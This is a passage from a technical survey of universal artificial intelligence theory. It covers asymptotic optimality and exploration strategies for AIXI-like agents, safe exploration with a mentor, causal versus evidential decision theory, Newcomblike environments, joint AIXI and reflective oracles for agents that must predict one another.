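This difficulty extends beyond AIXI. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, for any computable discount scheme. Suppose the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, and let γ = 0.9. If a policy went down three times in a row infinitely often, its value at the start of each such run would be at most about 0.36, while the optimal value is 0.5. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must therefore stop doing this after some step T. Now change the environment so that three downs in a row after T unlock a reward of 1 for every later "down". The policy never discovers the change because it no longer goes down three times in a row. Its value after T is at most 0.5, while always going down has a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73.

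No computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal either, because an environment can run the policy's program and give a reward of 1 only when the agent takes a different action from the one the program outputs. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) say in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that a simple modification extends this result to computable policies that use randomness, at least for strong optimality. Lattimore and Hutter think such hostile environments are unusual in practice, except where the environment contains another learner.

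The third obstacle is farsightedness. With the weights γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)), the horizon grows with the agent's age, and no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments. To discover a reward that takes a long effort to reach, the agent would sometimes have to explore for as long as it has already been running, and doing so repeatedly would permanently lower its average value. In ergodic Markov decision processes, by contrast, a growing horizon lets AIXI succeed.

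Lattimore and Hutter find a weakly optimal agent for deterministic computable environments with geometric discounting, though the agent itself is not computable. It keeps a list of environments and acts as if the first one consistent with its history were the true one. At each step t, it also has probability 1/t of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log t steps. Shorter bursts would not be enough, because some rewards appear only after a whole sequence of unpromising actions.

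### Exploring by sampling an environment

Randomness helps because an agent can let its probability of exploring fall to zero and still explore infinitely often, for example by exploring with probability 1/t at step t. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, obtain this behaviour from an idea that William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Keeping to one draw for a whole horizon lets the agent finish plans whose rewards come late. The tolerance, which limits how much of the discounted future the horizon leaves out, shrinks towards zero over time.

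Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment. The true environment's posterior weight does not tend to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns how much reward the best policy yields. If another environment predicts more reward, the agent eventually draws that one too and finds that the prediction is wrong.

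Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it resamples only at intervals. Suppose one action gives an immediate reward of 1/2, while pressing another action twice might, from some unknown step onwards, lead to something better, but in fact never does. The agent keeps returning to this test forever, though less and less often. After the first press, giving up is best and is worth γ/2. But the agent is committed to the test until it resamples, so it presses again, which leaves at most γ²/2. With γ = 0.9, the gap is at least 0.045 on infinitely many occasions. Leike and colleagues left open whether the agent is weakly optimal, though both papers by Cohen, Catt and Hutter list it as weakly optimal.

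Thompson sampling also has sublinear regret if the environment is recoverable. An environment is recoverable if an agent that switches to the best policy after t steps of the worst possible behaviour loses almost nothing in expected value when t is large. Traps violate this condition. Geometric discounting makes it hard to satisfy even without traps, because the horizon stays the same length and recovery must get faster over time. A discount scheme whose horizon grows roughly like √t avoids that problem, and Leike and colleagues show that this growth is slow enough for their theorem.

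An agent with this guarantee can lose a lot of reward early on. Another example in the paper has 1,001 slot machines. The first is known to pay 0.99, exactly one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Suppose the agent thinks each of the others is equally likely to be the one that pays 1. With γ = 0.9, a Bayes-optimal agent plays the first machine forever and loses 10 units of reward over 1,000 steps. Thompson sampling searches for the machine that pays 1 and loses about 500.

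### Exploring for information

An agent can also explore in order to learn, without asking what the knowledge is worth in reward. The usual measure of what it learns from a further stretch of history h′ is the information gain

IG(h′ | h) = Σ_ν w(ν | h h′) · log [w(ν | h h′) / w(ν | h)],

which is large if h′ changes the agent's beliefs a lot. In the example with the trap, if w = 1/4, taking B has an expected information gain of 0.81 bits and taking A has none. An agent called BayesExp, which Lattimore designed in 2013, acts Bayes-optimally unless the expected gain from exploring exceeds a threshold that falls over time. It then explores for a whole effective horizon. It is weakly optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

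Cohen and colleagues' 2019 agent, Inq, was the first strongly asymptotically optimal agent for all computable environments, including random ones. It considers "expeditions" of every length m, each of which is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain. At each step, it follows a given expedition with probability

min { 1/(m²(m+1)), η · expected information gain },

where η is a constant. It also considers expeditions that it could have begun up to m − 1 steps earlier, so it always has some chance of completing one. To do so it has to choose the same expedition at random m times in a row. That looks wasteful, but an agent that committed itself to long expeditions would have a large gap at the start of each one, as Thompson sampling does.

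The proof relies on the finite entropy of Inq's prior, which limits the total information the agent can expect to gain over its lifetime. If the probability of some expedition stayed above a fixed level infinitely often, the agent would complete infinitely many informative expeditions and exceed that limit. The probability of exploring therefore tends to zero, and so does the agent's uncertainty about any plan of fixed length. Because the argument applies to plans of fixed length, the result requires a bounded horizon, and Cohen and colleagues suspect that strong optimality is impossible without one. In their tests on 20 × 20 grids with a single source of reward, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling, but the approximations they used planned only six steps ahead.

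Simpler methods work only in smaller classes of environments. Acting at random with probability 1/t at step t can miss an effect that appears only at increasingly rare steps. The optimistic agent in Sunehag and Hutter (2012), *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, acts as if the most favourable environment still under consideration were the true one. Their guarantee covers finite and compact classes.

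### The danger of thorough exploration

In the example with the trap, Thompson sampling takes B as soon as it draws the environment in which B is good. If w = 1/100, this takes 100 draws on average, and the agent is then 99 per cent likely to lose all future reward. The Bayes-optimal agent would never take B. Cohen and colleagues (2020) show that something like this happens to every asymptotically optimal agent in a sufficiently dangerous environment.

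The proof assumes that the agent's value eventually stays below some fixed number less than 1, so that it never reaches a heaven where it could safely stop exploring. The first step is the "Try Everything" lemma. For any computable policy, any number of steps m, and any situation that a program can recognise and that occurs infinitely often, a strongly optimal agent follows the policy for m steps from that situation infinitely often. If the agent did so only ten times, its experience would also be consistent with a computable environment that is identical to the true one except that the eleventh attempt leads to maximal reward forever. Strong optimality requires the agent to do well in that environment too, so it cannot stop at ten.

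Suppose the agent keeps getting opportunities to destroy itself, and some computable policy would destroy it each time with probability at least ε. By the lemma, the agent follows that policy infinitely often. Its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below 1 per cent for ε = 0.01 and n = 500. So with probability 1, the agent is eventually destroyed or stops getting such opportunities. Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated in the second case. For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only opportunities that arise in a positive fraction of all steps.

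"Incapacitated" is a strong word for what the theorem establishes, because an agent that someone has moved to a permanently safe place also counts. Cohen and colleagues grant that a chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself. They argue that an advanced agent in the physical world is different, because almost any useful ability could also be used for self-destruction, which is why mental hospitals restrict access to pens. The theorem also doesn't specify when the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated. The result is still worrying because it assumes so little about the agent. Researchers already knew that agents with sublinear regret in ergodic environments fall into traps when traps exist. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, but agents that meet it fall into traps too. Cohen and colleagues therefore regard AIXI's tendency to stop exploring as reasonable.

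### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It usually takes the Bayes-optimal action, but sometimes defers to a mentor, such as a human, who must be safe but need not be good at the task. The probability of deferring depends on how much Mentee expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy. If Mentee's horizon is bounded and its beliefs include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, then with probability 1 it defers less and less often, and in the limit its value is at least as high as the mentor's.

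Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on 10 × 10 grids where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee beat Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The test favours Mentee, since the other agents had no mentor, but it confirms that Mentee can do well with a weak one.

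Mentee is not guaranteed to find the best policy, because it may never learn that B is good if the mentor never takes B. It is also not entirely safe, because the mentor controls only its exploration. If w = 0.7, Mentee calculates that B is better and takes it without consulting the mentor.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent addresses this second weakness. It ranks environments by their current weight and keeps the most probable ones until their total weight exceeds a number β. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among them:

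max over π of min over the retained ν of V_ν^π(h).

With w = 0.7 and β = 0.95, the agent keeps both environments. In the worst case, B is worth 0 and A is worth 0.6, so the agent plays A. It plays B only if w exceeds β. To decide whether to defer to its mentor, the agent draws an environment and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor's value in that draw exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. In the limit, this agent also does at least as well as its mentor and almost never defers.

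In return, the agent is unlikely to be the first to cause any given event E, even if its designers never thought of E or could not define it. Consider an environment μ_E that matches the true one until E happens and then pays nothing. If E has never happened, the evidence cannot distinguish μ_E from the truth. As long as the agent keeps μ_E in its set, any plan that causes E immediately has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. The probability that it ever causes E for the first time without the mentor is at most

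(1 − β) / w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight. The theorem requires that a program can detect E within the limits on time and memory that define the agent's class of environments.

The bound requires extreme pessimism if the prior is spread over many environments. If μ_E has a 120-bit program and its weight is 2^(−120), keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires a β within about 10^(−38) of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first, so that the agent starts with most of its belief on the true environment and close variants of it. The agent is also intractable except for very simple classes of environments.

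The agent's greatest limitation is that it avoids novelty, because the theorem applies to good events as well as disasters. A sufficiently pessimistic agent sees no value in causing anything that has never happened before. It can still improve on its mentor in familiar ways. If heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2 and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

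Two simpler forms of supervision are less suitable here. In the first, the agent takes only actions that it has seen the mentor take in the same state. Vanessa Kosoy proved in 2019 that such an agent has finite regret in finite Markov decision processes if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, but in general environments the same history never occurs twice. In the second, the mentor vetoes dangerous actions, but people may fail to recognise a complicated route to disaster even if they would never have taken it themselves. As of 2020, Cohen and colleagues knew of no stronger guarantee than matching a mentor that held in all computable environments without dooming the agent to destruction or incapacitation.

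## The agent's own action as intervention and as evidence

An agent with a mentor can learn from the mentor's choices. If a mentor who knows where the traps are goes left, the agent has reason to think that left is safe. If the agent goes left without that knowledge, it has no new reason to think so. AIXI's update rule respects this difference, because the weights change only when a percept arrives:

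w(ν | h a) = w(ν | h)

w(ν | h a e) = w(ν | h) · ν(e | h a) / ξ(e | h a).

The alternative is to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts with one model. A universe λ is a single probability rule that generates both, and M is a mixture of universes with weights w(λ). Since each universe also predicts the agent's next action, Bayes' rule now applies twice per step:

w(λ | h a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / M(a | h)

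w(λ | h a e) = w(λ | h a) · λ(e | h a) / M(e | h a).

Under this second rule, the agent's beliefs shift as soon as it acts, towards the universes that gave the action a high probability.

When an agent treats its own action as evidence, the resulting shift in its beliefs need not affect what it expects to observe. Suppose every universe combines a policy with an environment, and the agent's prior treats the two as independent. An action then changes the agent's beliefs about the policy but not about the environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) show in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the agent then predicts the same percepts as an ordinary mixture environment. Whether the agent treats its action as evidence or as an intervention matters when it believes that something hidden in the world is correlated with its actions.

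### Self-delusion

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use a small example to show how the second rule can go wrong. A prize lies on the left or the right with equal chance, and a frog sits on the other side. A model has watched an expert who always knew where the prize was and always went to it. The model now has to act in the expert's place without knowing where the prize is. It has no reason to prefer either side, so it picks one at random, say left. If θ is the side with the prize, Bayes' rule gives

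P(θ = left | left) = (½ · 1) / (½ · 1 + ½ · 0) = 1.

The model now assigns probability 1 to the prize being on the left, and it would have done the same for the right if the agent had gone right. The agent therefore always predicts the prize but finds the frog half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

The factors 1 and 0 describe how the expert chose, but the expert did not make this choice. The correct calculation treats the action as an intervention, written do(left), which means that something outside the usual process has set the action. The factor for the action then drops out:

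P(θ = left | do(left)) = ½ / (½ + ½) = ½.

When updating its beliefs over many steps, the agent includes a factor for each observation but not for its own actions, as AIXI does. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) had already stated this principle. If the agent then draws a θ from its beliefs and does what the expert would do for that θ, it is using Thompson sampling.

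More experience does not necessarily remove the delusion. In another example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose an imitator doesn't know which machine is best and treats its own actions as evidence. Each time it plays a machine, that machine's odds of being the best, relative to any given other, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the machine doesn't pay, the odds fall by a factor of only 3, so playing and losing still doubles them. Once the imitator is almost certain of a wrong machine, its own choices add an average of about 0.90 per step to the logarithm of the odds against the right one. The payouts subtract only about 0.38, so the imitator becomes ever more certain. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each way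 of treating actions. When the imitator treated its actions as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it mostly played the best machine by the end of all three.

The delusion disappears if the observations reveal what the expert knew. If the model can see where the prize is, both rules give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues think many practical domains come close to this. They expect more trouble in ambiguous cases, such as a chatbot that guesses what is on a restaurant's menu and then treats its own sentence as evidence about the menu.

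Treating actions as interventions requires knowing the causal order, which data alone cannot supply. Suppose the agent chose first and someone then put the prize on the side it chose. The joint probabilities of actions, sides and rewards would be the same as before, but do(left) would now guarantee that the prize is on the left. A model that has learned only the joint probabilities cannot distinguish the two cases.

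This makes it hard to learn the right behaviour from recordings. Ortega and colleagues show that an expert can teach the behaviour by watching the agent act and revealing at each step what the expert would have done. The agent is penalised if it gave the expert's action a low probability, but the interaction continues from the agent's own action. A recording can't provide this feedback, because it no longer applies once the agent departs from it. Switching to another recording that contains the agent's action doesn't help, since the prize may have been somewhere else in that recording. In 2021 they considered learning from recordings alone an open problem.

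### Causal and evidential decision theory over many steps

Philosophers have long disagreed about the same question. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected reward given that the agent takes it. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected reward if the agent sets it by intervention. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, by Tom Everitt, Leike and Hutter, extends both theories to agents that act repeatedly. In its model μ, a hidden state s can influence both the agent's actions and its percepts. The theories differ in the probability they give to the next percept e:

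- causal: Σ_s μ(s | h) · μ(e | s, h a)
- action-evidential: Σ_s μ(s | h a) · μ(e | s, h a)
- policy-evidential: Σ_s μ(s | h, π) · μ(e | s, h, π)

In the last line, the agent conditions on following policy π until the end of its lifetime, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. Under each theory, the agent computes values backwards from the end, adding the next reward to the value of what follows it. Causal decision theory has no separate version for policies, because intervening on later actions gives no evidence about the next percept.

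In all three versions, *past* actions count as evidence, so even the causal version differs from AIXI's rule. Suppose an agent points to one side, receives a blank percept, and then has to open a box. In its model, the side it points to matches the prize's location 99 per cent of the time. Before it points left, the causal agent assigns a probability of 50 per cent to the prize being on the left. Afterwards the action is part of its history and the probability rises to 99 per cent, whereas under AIXI's rule it would stay at 50 per cent. Past actions count because an agent's behaviour can reveal something about its own condition. In the paper's example, looking at cat pictures online may be evidence of bad air in the room.

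The best-known disagreement between the two theories is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. By evidence, the two choices are worth

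opaque box only: 0.99 · 1,000,000 = 990,000

both boxes: 0.01 · 1,001,000 + 0.99 · 1,000 = 11,000.

In causal reasoning, the probability q that the opaque box is full is the same for both choices, because the choice cannot change what is in the box. Taking only the opaque box is then worth q · $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q · $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is and however accurate the predictor is. Of the 931 philosophers who responded to a 2009 survey, 31.4 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one.

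Evidential reasoning favours taking one box when the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Everitt, Leike and Hutter therefore expect problems with this structure to be common. For example, employers predict whether employees are trustworthy, and someone who can read an AI system's source code may predict its actions with accuracy well above that threshold.

A second problem favours the causal side. An agent decides whether to pet a kitten in a world where a parasite attracts its hosts to cats. Petting is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10. Half of all agents are infected. In the model, an infected agent has an 80 per cent chance of petting the kitten and a healthy one has a 20 per cent chance.

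| Problem | Action | Value by evidence | Value by causal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | opaque box only | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Newcomb | both boxes | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Parasite | pet the kitten | −7 | −4 |
| Parasite | leave it | −2 | −5 |

The causal values for Newcomb's problem assume q = 1/2. The evidential agent doesn't pet the kitten because petting it would be evidence that the agent is infected. But refraining cannot cure an infection, and it lowers the agent's utility by 1 whether or not the agent is infected.

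The two evidential theories lead to different choices when the agent can first see a doctor, who removes the parasite but lowers the agent's utility by 4. Without the visit, a healthy agent is certain to meet a kitten, and an infected one meets a kitten with probability 1/5. The action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it goes. The policy-evidential agent also takes into account that it would not pet a kitten if it met one. This lowers its probability of being infected from 0.5 to about 0.35 before it has observed anything. Skipping the doctor is then worth about −3.5, so it doesn't go.

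Acting over several steps also creates new disadvantages for both kinds of agent in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Under both theories, it takes both boxes once it has seen the contents. An evidential agent foresees this and refuses to look, even though looking is free. Suppose instead that, before the prediction, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. An evidential agent takes one box without the contract. A causal agent signs it, because the contract makes the predictor expect it to take one box, and ends up with $700,000 instead of an expected $501,000.

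Everitt, Leike and Hutter judge a theory by how much the agent wins. By that standard each theory fails in one of the two problems, and they conclude that neither is the final answer. The causal theory's decisions also depend on what the modeller puts in the hidden state. The modeller can move the uncertainty from the hidden state into chance events in the environment without changing the probability of any history. The evidential agents' decisions then stay the same, but the causal agent now decides as the action-evidential one does, because no hidden state remains for the action to be evidence about. The paper gives no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

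### Environments that depend on the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that respond directly to the agent's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. Its practical example is a self-driving car. If a test car drives carefully on randomly chosen days and other drivers don't know which days, careful driving may look well worth the extra time. Once many such cars are on the road and known to be timid, other drivers cut them off, which makes careful driving slower and reduces its safety advantage.

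An opponent that estimates the agent's policy from its past moves, like the one that keeps a tally in the first section, is still an ordinary environment ν. An environment that reads the agent's code is not, because the same history and action can lead to different percepts under different policies.

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the agent takes only the opaque box. With probability p, that box contains 10, and otherwise it is empty. The transparent box adds 5. Taking one box therefore earns 10p on average and taking both earns 10p + 5, so the policy as a whole earns

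p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy always takes one box and earns 10. But at every value of p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. An agent that learns a separate value for each action, as Q-learning does, detects this difference and shifts towards taking both. If it settles on a policy at all, that policy takes both boxes and earns 5.

A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if an agent's value estimates become accurate and it eventually picks the actions with the highest estimates, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. A ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions depend continuously on the policy.

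The agent may still never reach a ratifiable policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death, who can predict the traveller's policy, waits in one of them. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose by a fair coin toss. An agent that almost always takes the action it currently prefers can't choose with equal probability, so it keeps changing which city it prefers. Softmax agents, whose choice probabilities rise smoothly with the estimated values, did converge to the right probabilities in an asymmetric version of the problem, provided their choices became less random slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which such agents almost surely never converge.

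The result for Newcomb's problem depends on the predictor responding to the policy. If it instead predicts each individual action with fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, Bell and colleagues note that the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. A value learner that tries both choices then finds that taking one box pays more. AIXI can learn this too, because its class includes an environment with these payoffs. After the agent takes one box, the environment pays $1,000,000 with probability 0.99. After the agent takes both, it pays $1,000 plus a further $1,000,000 with probability 0.01. This description is the same whether the box was filled before or after the choice. An agent that treats its actions as inputs therefore need not take both boxes, if it has played often enough to learn how rewards vary with its choices.

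When the environment does respond to the policy, one remedy is to learn the value of whole policies instead of single actions. Bell and colleagues report that earlier studies usually found such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected reward among those considered. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements a different agent for simple problems of this type, which plans to maximize the lowest expected reward its beliefs allow. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues consider environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well in many such environments, and propose a set of them as a test of self-reflection.

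### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter examine what happens if AIXI uses the second update rule. Researchers had usually assumed that such an agent would fail, but had not proved it. Let M be Solomonoff's mixture over whole sequences of actions and percepts. Joint AIXI predicts percepts with

M(e | h a) = Σ_λ w(λ | h a) · λ(e | h a)

and then plans as AIXI does, with M in place of ξ. The weights now depend on the actions, so each action in the planning tree favours the universes that made it likely. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of action-evidential decision theory. They also call it somewhat short-sighted, because the agent doesn't condition on the later actions it intends to take.

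Suppose an environment has two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward copies the action. AIXI's mixture ξ learns to predict this environment whatever the agent does, because the probability ξ gives to the whole sequence of percepts never falls below the environment's prior weight. Wyeth and Hutter prove that M has no such lower bound. For some sequences of actions, the probability that M gives to the correct percept does not converge to 1, and its probability for the whole sequence of percepts tends to 0. Their proof uses a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, who showed that Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn that every second bit repeats the one before it. The actions must form an incomputable sequence, because if a program could generate them, a universe that generated the same actions and copied them would have a positive weight and would come to dominate.

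Normalisation repairs this failure. M is a semimeasure, so its probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than one. Normalising means dividing each by their sum:

M(e | h a) / Σ_e′ M(e′ | h a).

For example, if M gives 0.6 to the correct percept, 0.001 to the wrong one and leaves 0.399 unassigned, the normalised probability of the correct percept is 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in every deterministic computable environment that keeps producing percepts, the normalised probability of the actual percept tends to 1, whatever the agent does. So even on the troublesome sequences, M learns which percept to rule out and fails only to learn that the sequence will continue. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that normalisation also works for environments that involve chance, but leave the question open.

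The failure is less damaging to joint AIXI because the proof lets an adversary choose the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own, and it may never produce a sequence that causes the failure. The agent's policy is harder to compute than any universe in its class, so Wyeth and Hutter have no useful guarantees about what M learns of the actions, and they assume the worst case. Nobody has therefore shown that joint AIXI behaves badly in the copying environment, or that it behaves well in general.

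They also define a second mixture, whose update rule lies between the other two. Each universe still assigns probabilities to both actions and percepts, but its weight changes only with how well it predicts percepts. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as either ξ or M does. It therefore also learns the copying environment.

### Universal imitation and the case for each rule

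In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) uses the same kind of weights for an agent that does not maximise reward. Each hypothesis is a program that generates complete interactions, and the agent updates its weights only on what the world produces. To act, it draws a hypothesis at random according to these weights and takes an action that the hypothesis would generate. The agent treats rewards as one kind of observation, alongside demonstrations, instructions and feedback.

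Ortega argues against counting actions as evidence by considering two programs that predict the same responses from the world but different actions. Suppose they start with equal weights, and one gives "left" a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.5. The agent then goes left with probability 0.7. If it goes left and counts that action as evidence, the first program's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.64, although the agent has learned nothing new about the world. If this continues, the agent becomes certain of one program or the other, with equal chances, and its later habits depend on which actions it happened to take early on. If it treats its actions as interventions instead, the weights stay at 0.5.

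An agent that never learns from its own actions needs another way to find out how to act. Ortega's solution is to have the world sometimes show it. Suppose the agent sees a series of questions. After each question, a coin toss decides whether the world supplies the answer or the agent has to. Let ρ be the probability that the agent has to answer. The target is the answer that the world would have given. If the program μ that generates the world's side has prior weight w(μ), the expected total divergence of the agent's answers from the target is at most

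ρ/(1−ρ) · ln(1/w(μ)),

where the divergence at each question is the expected logarithm of the target's probability for an answer divided by the agent's. If each question has only one correct answer, the same bound limits the expected number of mistakes. For a weight of 2^(−100), that is about 69 mistakes over an infinite future when ρ = 1/2, and about 624 when ρ = 0.9, because the agent then sees fewer answers for each one it has to give.

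The guarantee depends on the coin toss. If the world answers only the easy questions, or if the agent can tell in advance when it will have to answer, the agent may predict the world's answers well and still answer badly itself. Ortega does not claim that the agent earns high reward or acts safely, only that it learns to do what the world would have done in its place, which may be unwise.

Those who count actions as evidence can reply that the model in the prize example went wrong because it used the expert's habits to interpret its own choice. An agent that knew it was choosing blindly would give "left" a probability of 1/2 wherever the prize was, so ordinary conditioning would leave the probability that the prize is on the left at 1/2. Self-delusion is therefore a serious problem for predictors trained on other people's behaviour, but it does not show that an agent with an accurate self-model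 should ignore its own actions as evidence. A similar reply applies to the parasite problem. The figures of 80 and 20 per cent may fit people who act on an urge, but not an agent that decides by calculation. If the agent were equally likely to pet the kitten whether or not it was infected, petting would not be evidence of infection, and an agent using evidential reasoning would also pet it.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent's actions often provide real evidence about the world. Two AI systems may be copies of the same base model or may have reached similar solutions independently. Each system's choice is then evidence about what the other will do in a similar situation. Ignoring that evidence makes predictions worse on average and can rule out some forms of cooperation, which a later section covers.

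On balance, an agent whose model of actions comes from someone else is safer treating its own action as an intervention, while an agent with an accurate model of itself does better treating it as evidence. Even then, the agent must choose what to condition on. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that already knows its own policy learns nothing more about the opaque box from a single action. It takes both boxes if it conditions only on the action, and it has to condition on the policy to see the advantage of taking one.

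An accurate self-model is also hard to obtain for an agent like AIXI. The agent's beliefs would have to give positive weight to the process that generates its actions, and joint AIXI's beliefs are not guaranteed to do so. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective oracles the most promising approach, since they allow an agent's policy to be no harder to compute than the hypotheses the agent considers.

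## Environments that contain other agents of the same kind

Researchers first developed reflective oracles for agents that have to predict one another. AIXI's class of environments is too small for this. It consists of the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Suppose an environment is a game against a second AIXI, in which the first AIXI sees each of its opponent's moves. If this environment were in the class, a program could approximate the probability of every possible move from below and wait until one passed 1/2. The second AIXI's actual move has probability 1, so the wait would always end, and the program would have computed AIXI's policy. Leike and Hutter proved that no program can do that. The environment is therefore outside the class and has no weight in ξ. AIXI might still predict its opponent well, but the convergence theorems no longer guarantee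 it.

### Why adding the missing policy doesn't help

Adding AIXI's policy to the class, along with every environment that a program could build from it, still does not let two agents with the larger class represent each other. An agent with beliefs over the larger class has a new best policy, which lies outside that class. If the policy were inside, the class would also contain an environment that rewards the agent only for deviating from that policy, and the agent would eventually have to do so, as in the proof that AIXI is not computable. Any further addition fails for the same reason.

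In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) point out that more computing power doesn't enable an agent to predict others of the same kind. For example, a machine with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given ordinary program ever stops, can predict ordinary programs but not other machines with the same oracle.

The regress also appears in a single round of matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) suppose that both players are programs with unlimited computing power and that each knows the other's code. If each runs the other's program to see what it will do, neither ever finishes. If each could somehow predict the other's move, no pair of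 definite moves would be stable, because the player who was about to lose would switch.

Game theory avoids the difficulty by letting players randomise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin. Fallenstein and colleagues object that game theory treats players as special objects that the description of the game has to list, whereas for a physical agent, other agents are ordinary parts of the environment. The definition also doesn't explain how the players would come to expect the equilibrium.

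### Beliefs that contain a grain of truth

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) found a condition under which players who repeat the same game forever learn to predict each other's future play. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's moves, and plays a best response to its beliefs about the others' strategies. The condition is that every player's initial beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. The players' behaviour then approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing its own strategy.

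The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains each player's best response when every player considers all the policies in the class possible. Players who choose best responses then follow policies that the others already considered possible.

Small classes can do this. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 0.6 if they both cooperate and 0.2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Each policy in the class cooperates up to some step t, which may be infinite, or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever.

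Once either player has defected, defecting forever is the best response, so a player only has to decide when to defect first. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a player thinks its opponent will either start defecting at the next step or never be the first to defect. The player then defects now only if it considers a defection at the next step more than about 85 per cent likely. Some policy in the class is a best response whatever the player believes, and two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. If tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the class no longer always contains a best response. It may then be better to try cooperating again after a defection, and the best way to do so is not among the listed policies.

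### Two arguments that large classes must fail

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many repeated games, players whose beliefs meet a certain diversity condition each choose a strategy that the opponent had ruled out. In matching pennies, for example, suppose player 1 wins by matching player 2's move, and its best response to its beliefs is a deterministic policy σ. Player 2 sees the same history, so it could work out σ's next move and play the opposite. If player 1 learned to predict this, it would start to match player 2's moves, but σ never matches them. Player 1 therefore cannot learn to predict the reversal of σ, yet it would be strange for a class of policies to include σ and exclude its reversal. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised the result.

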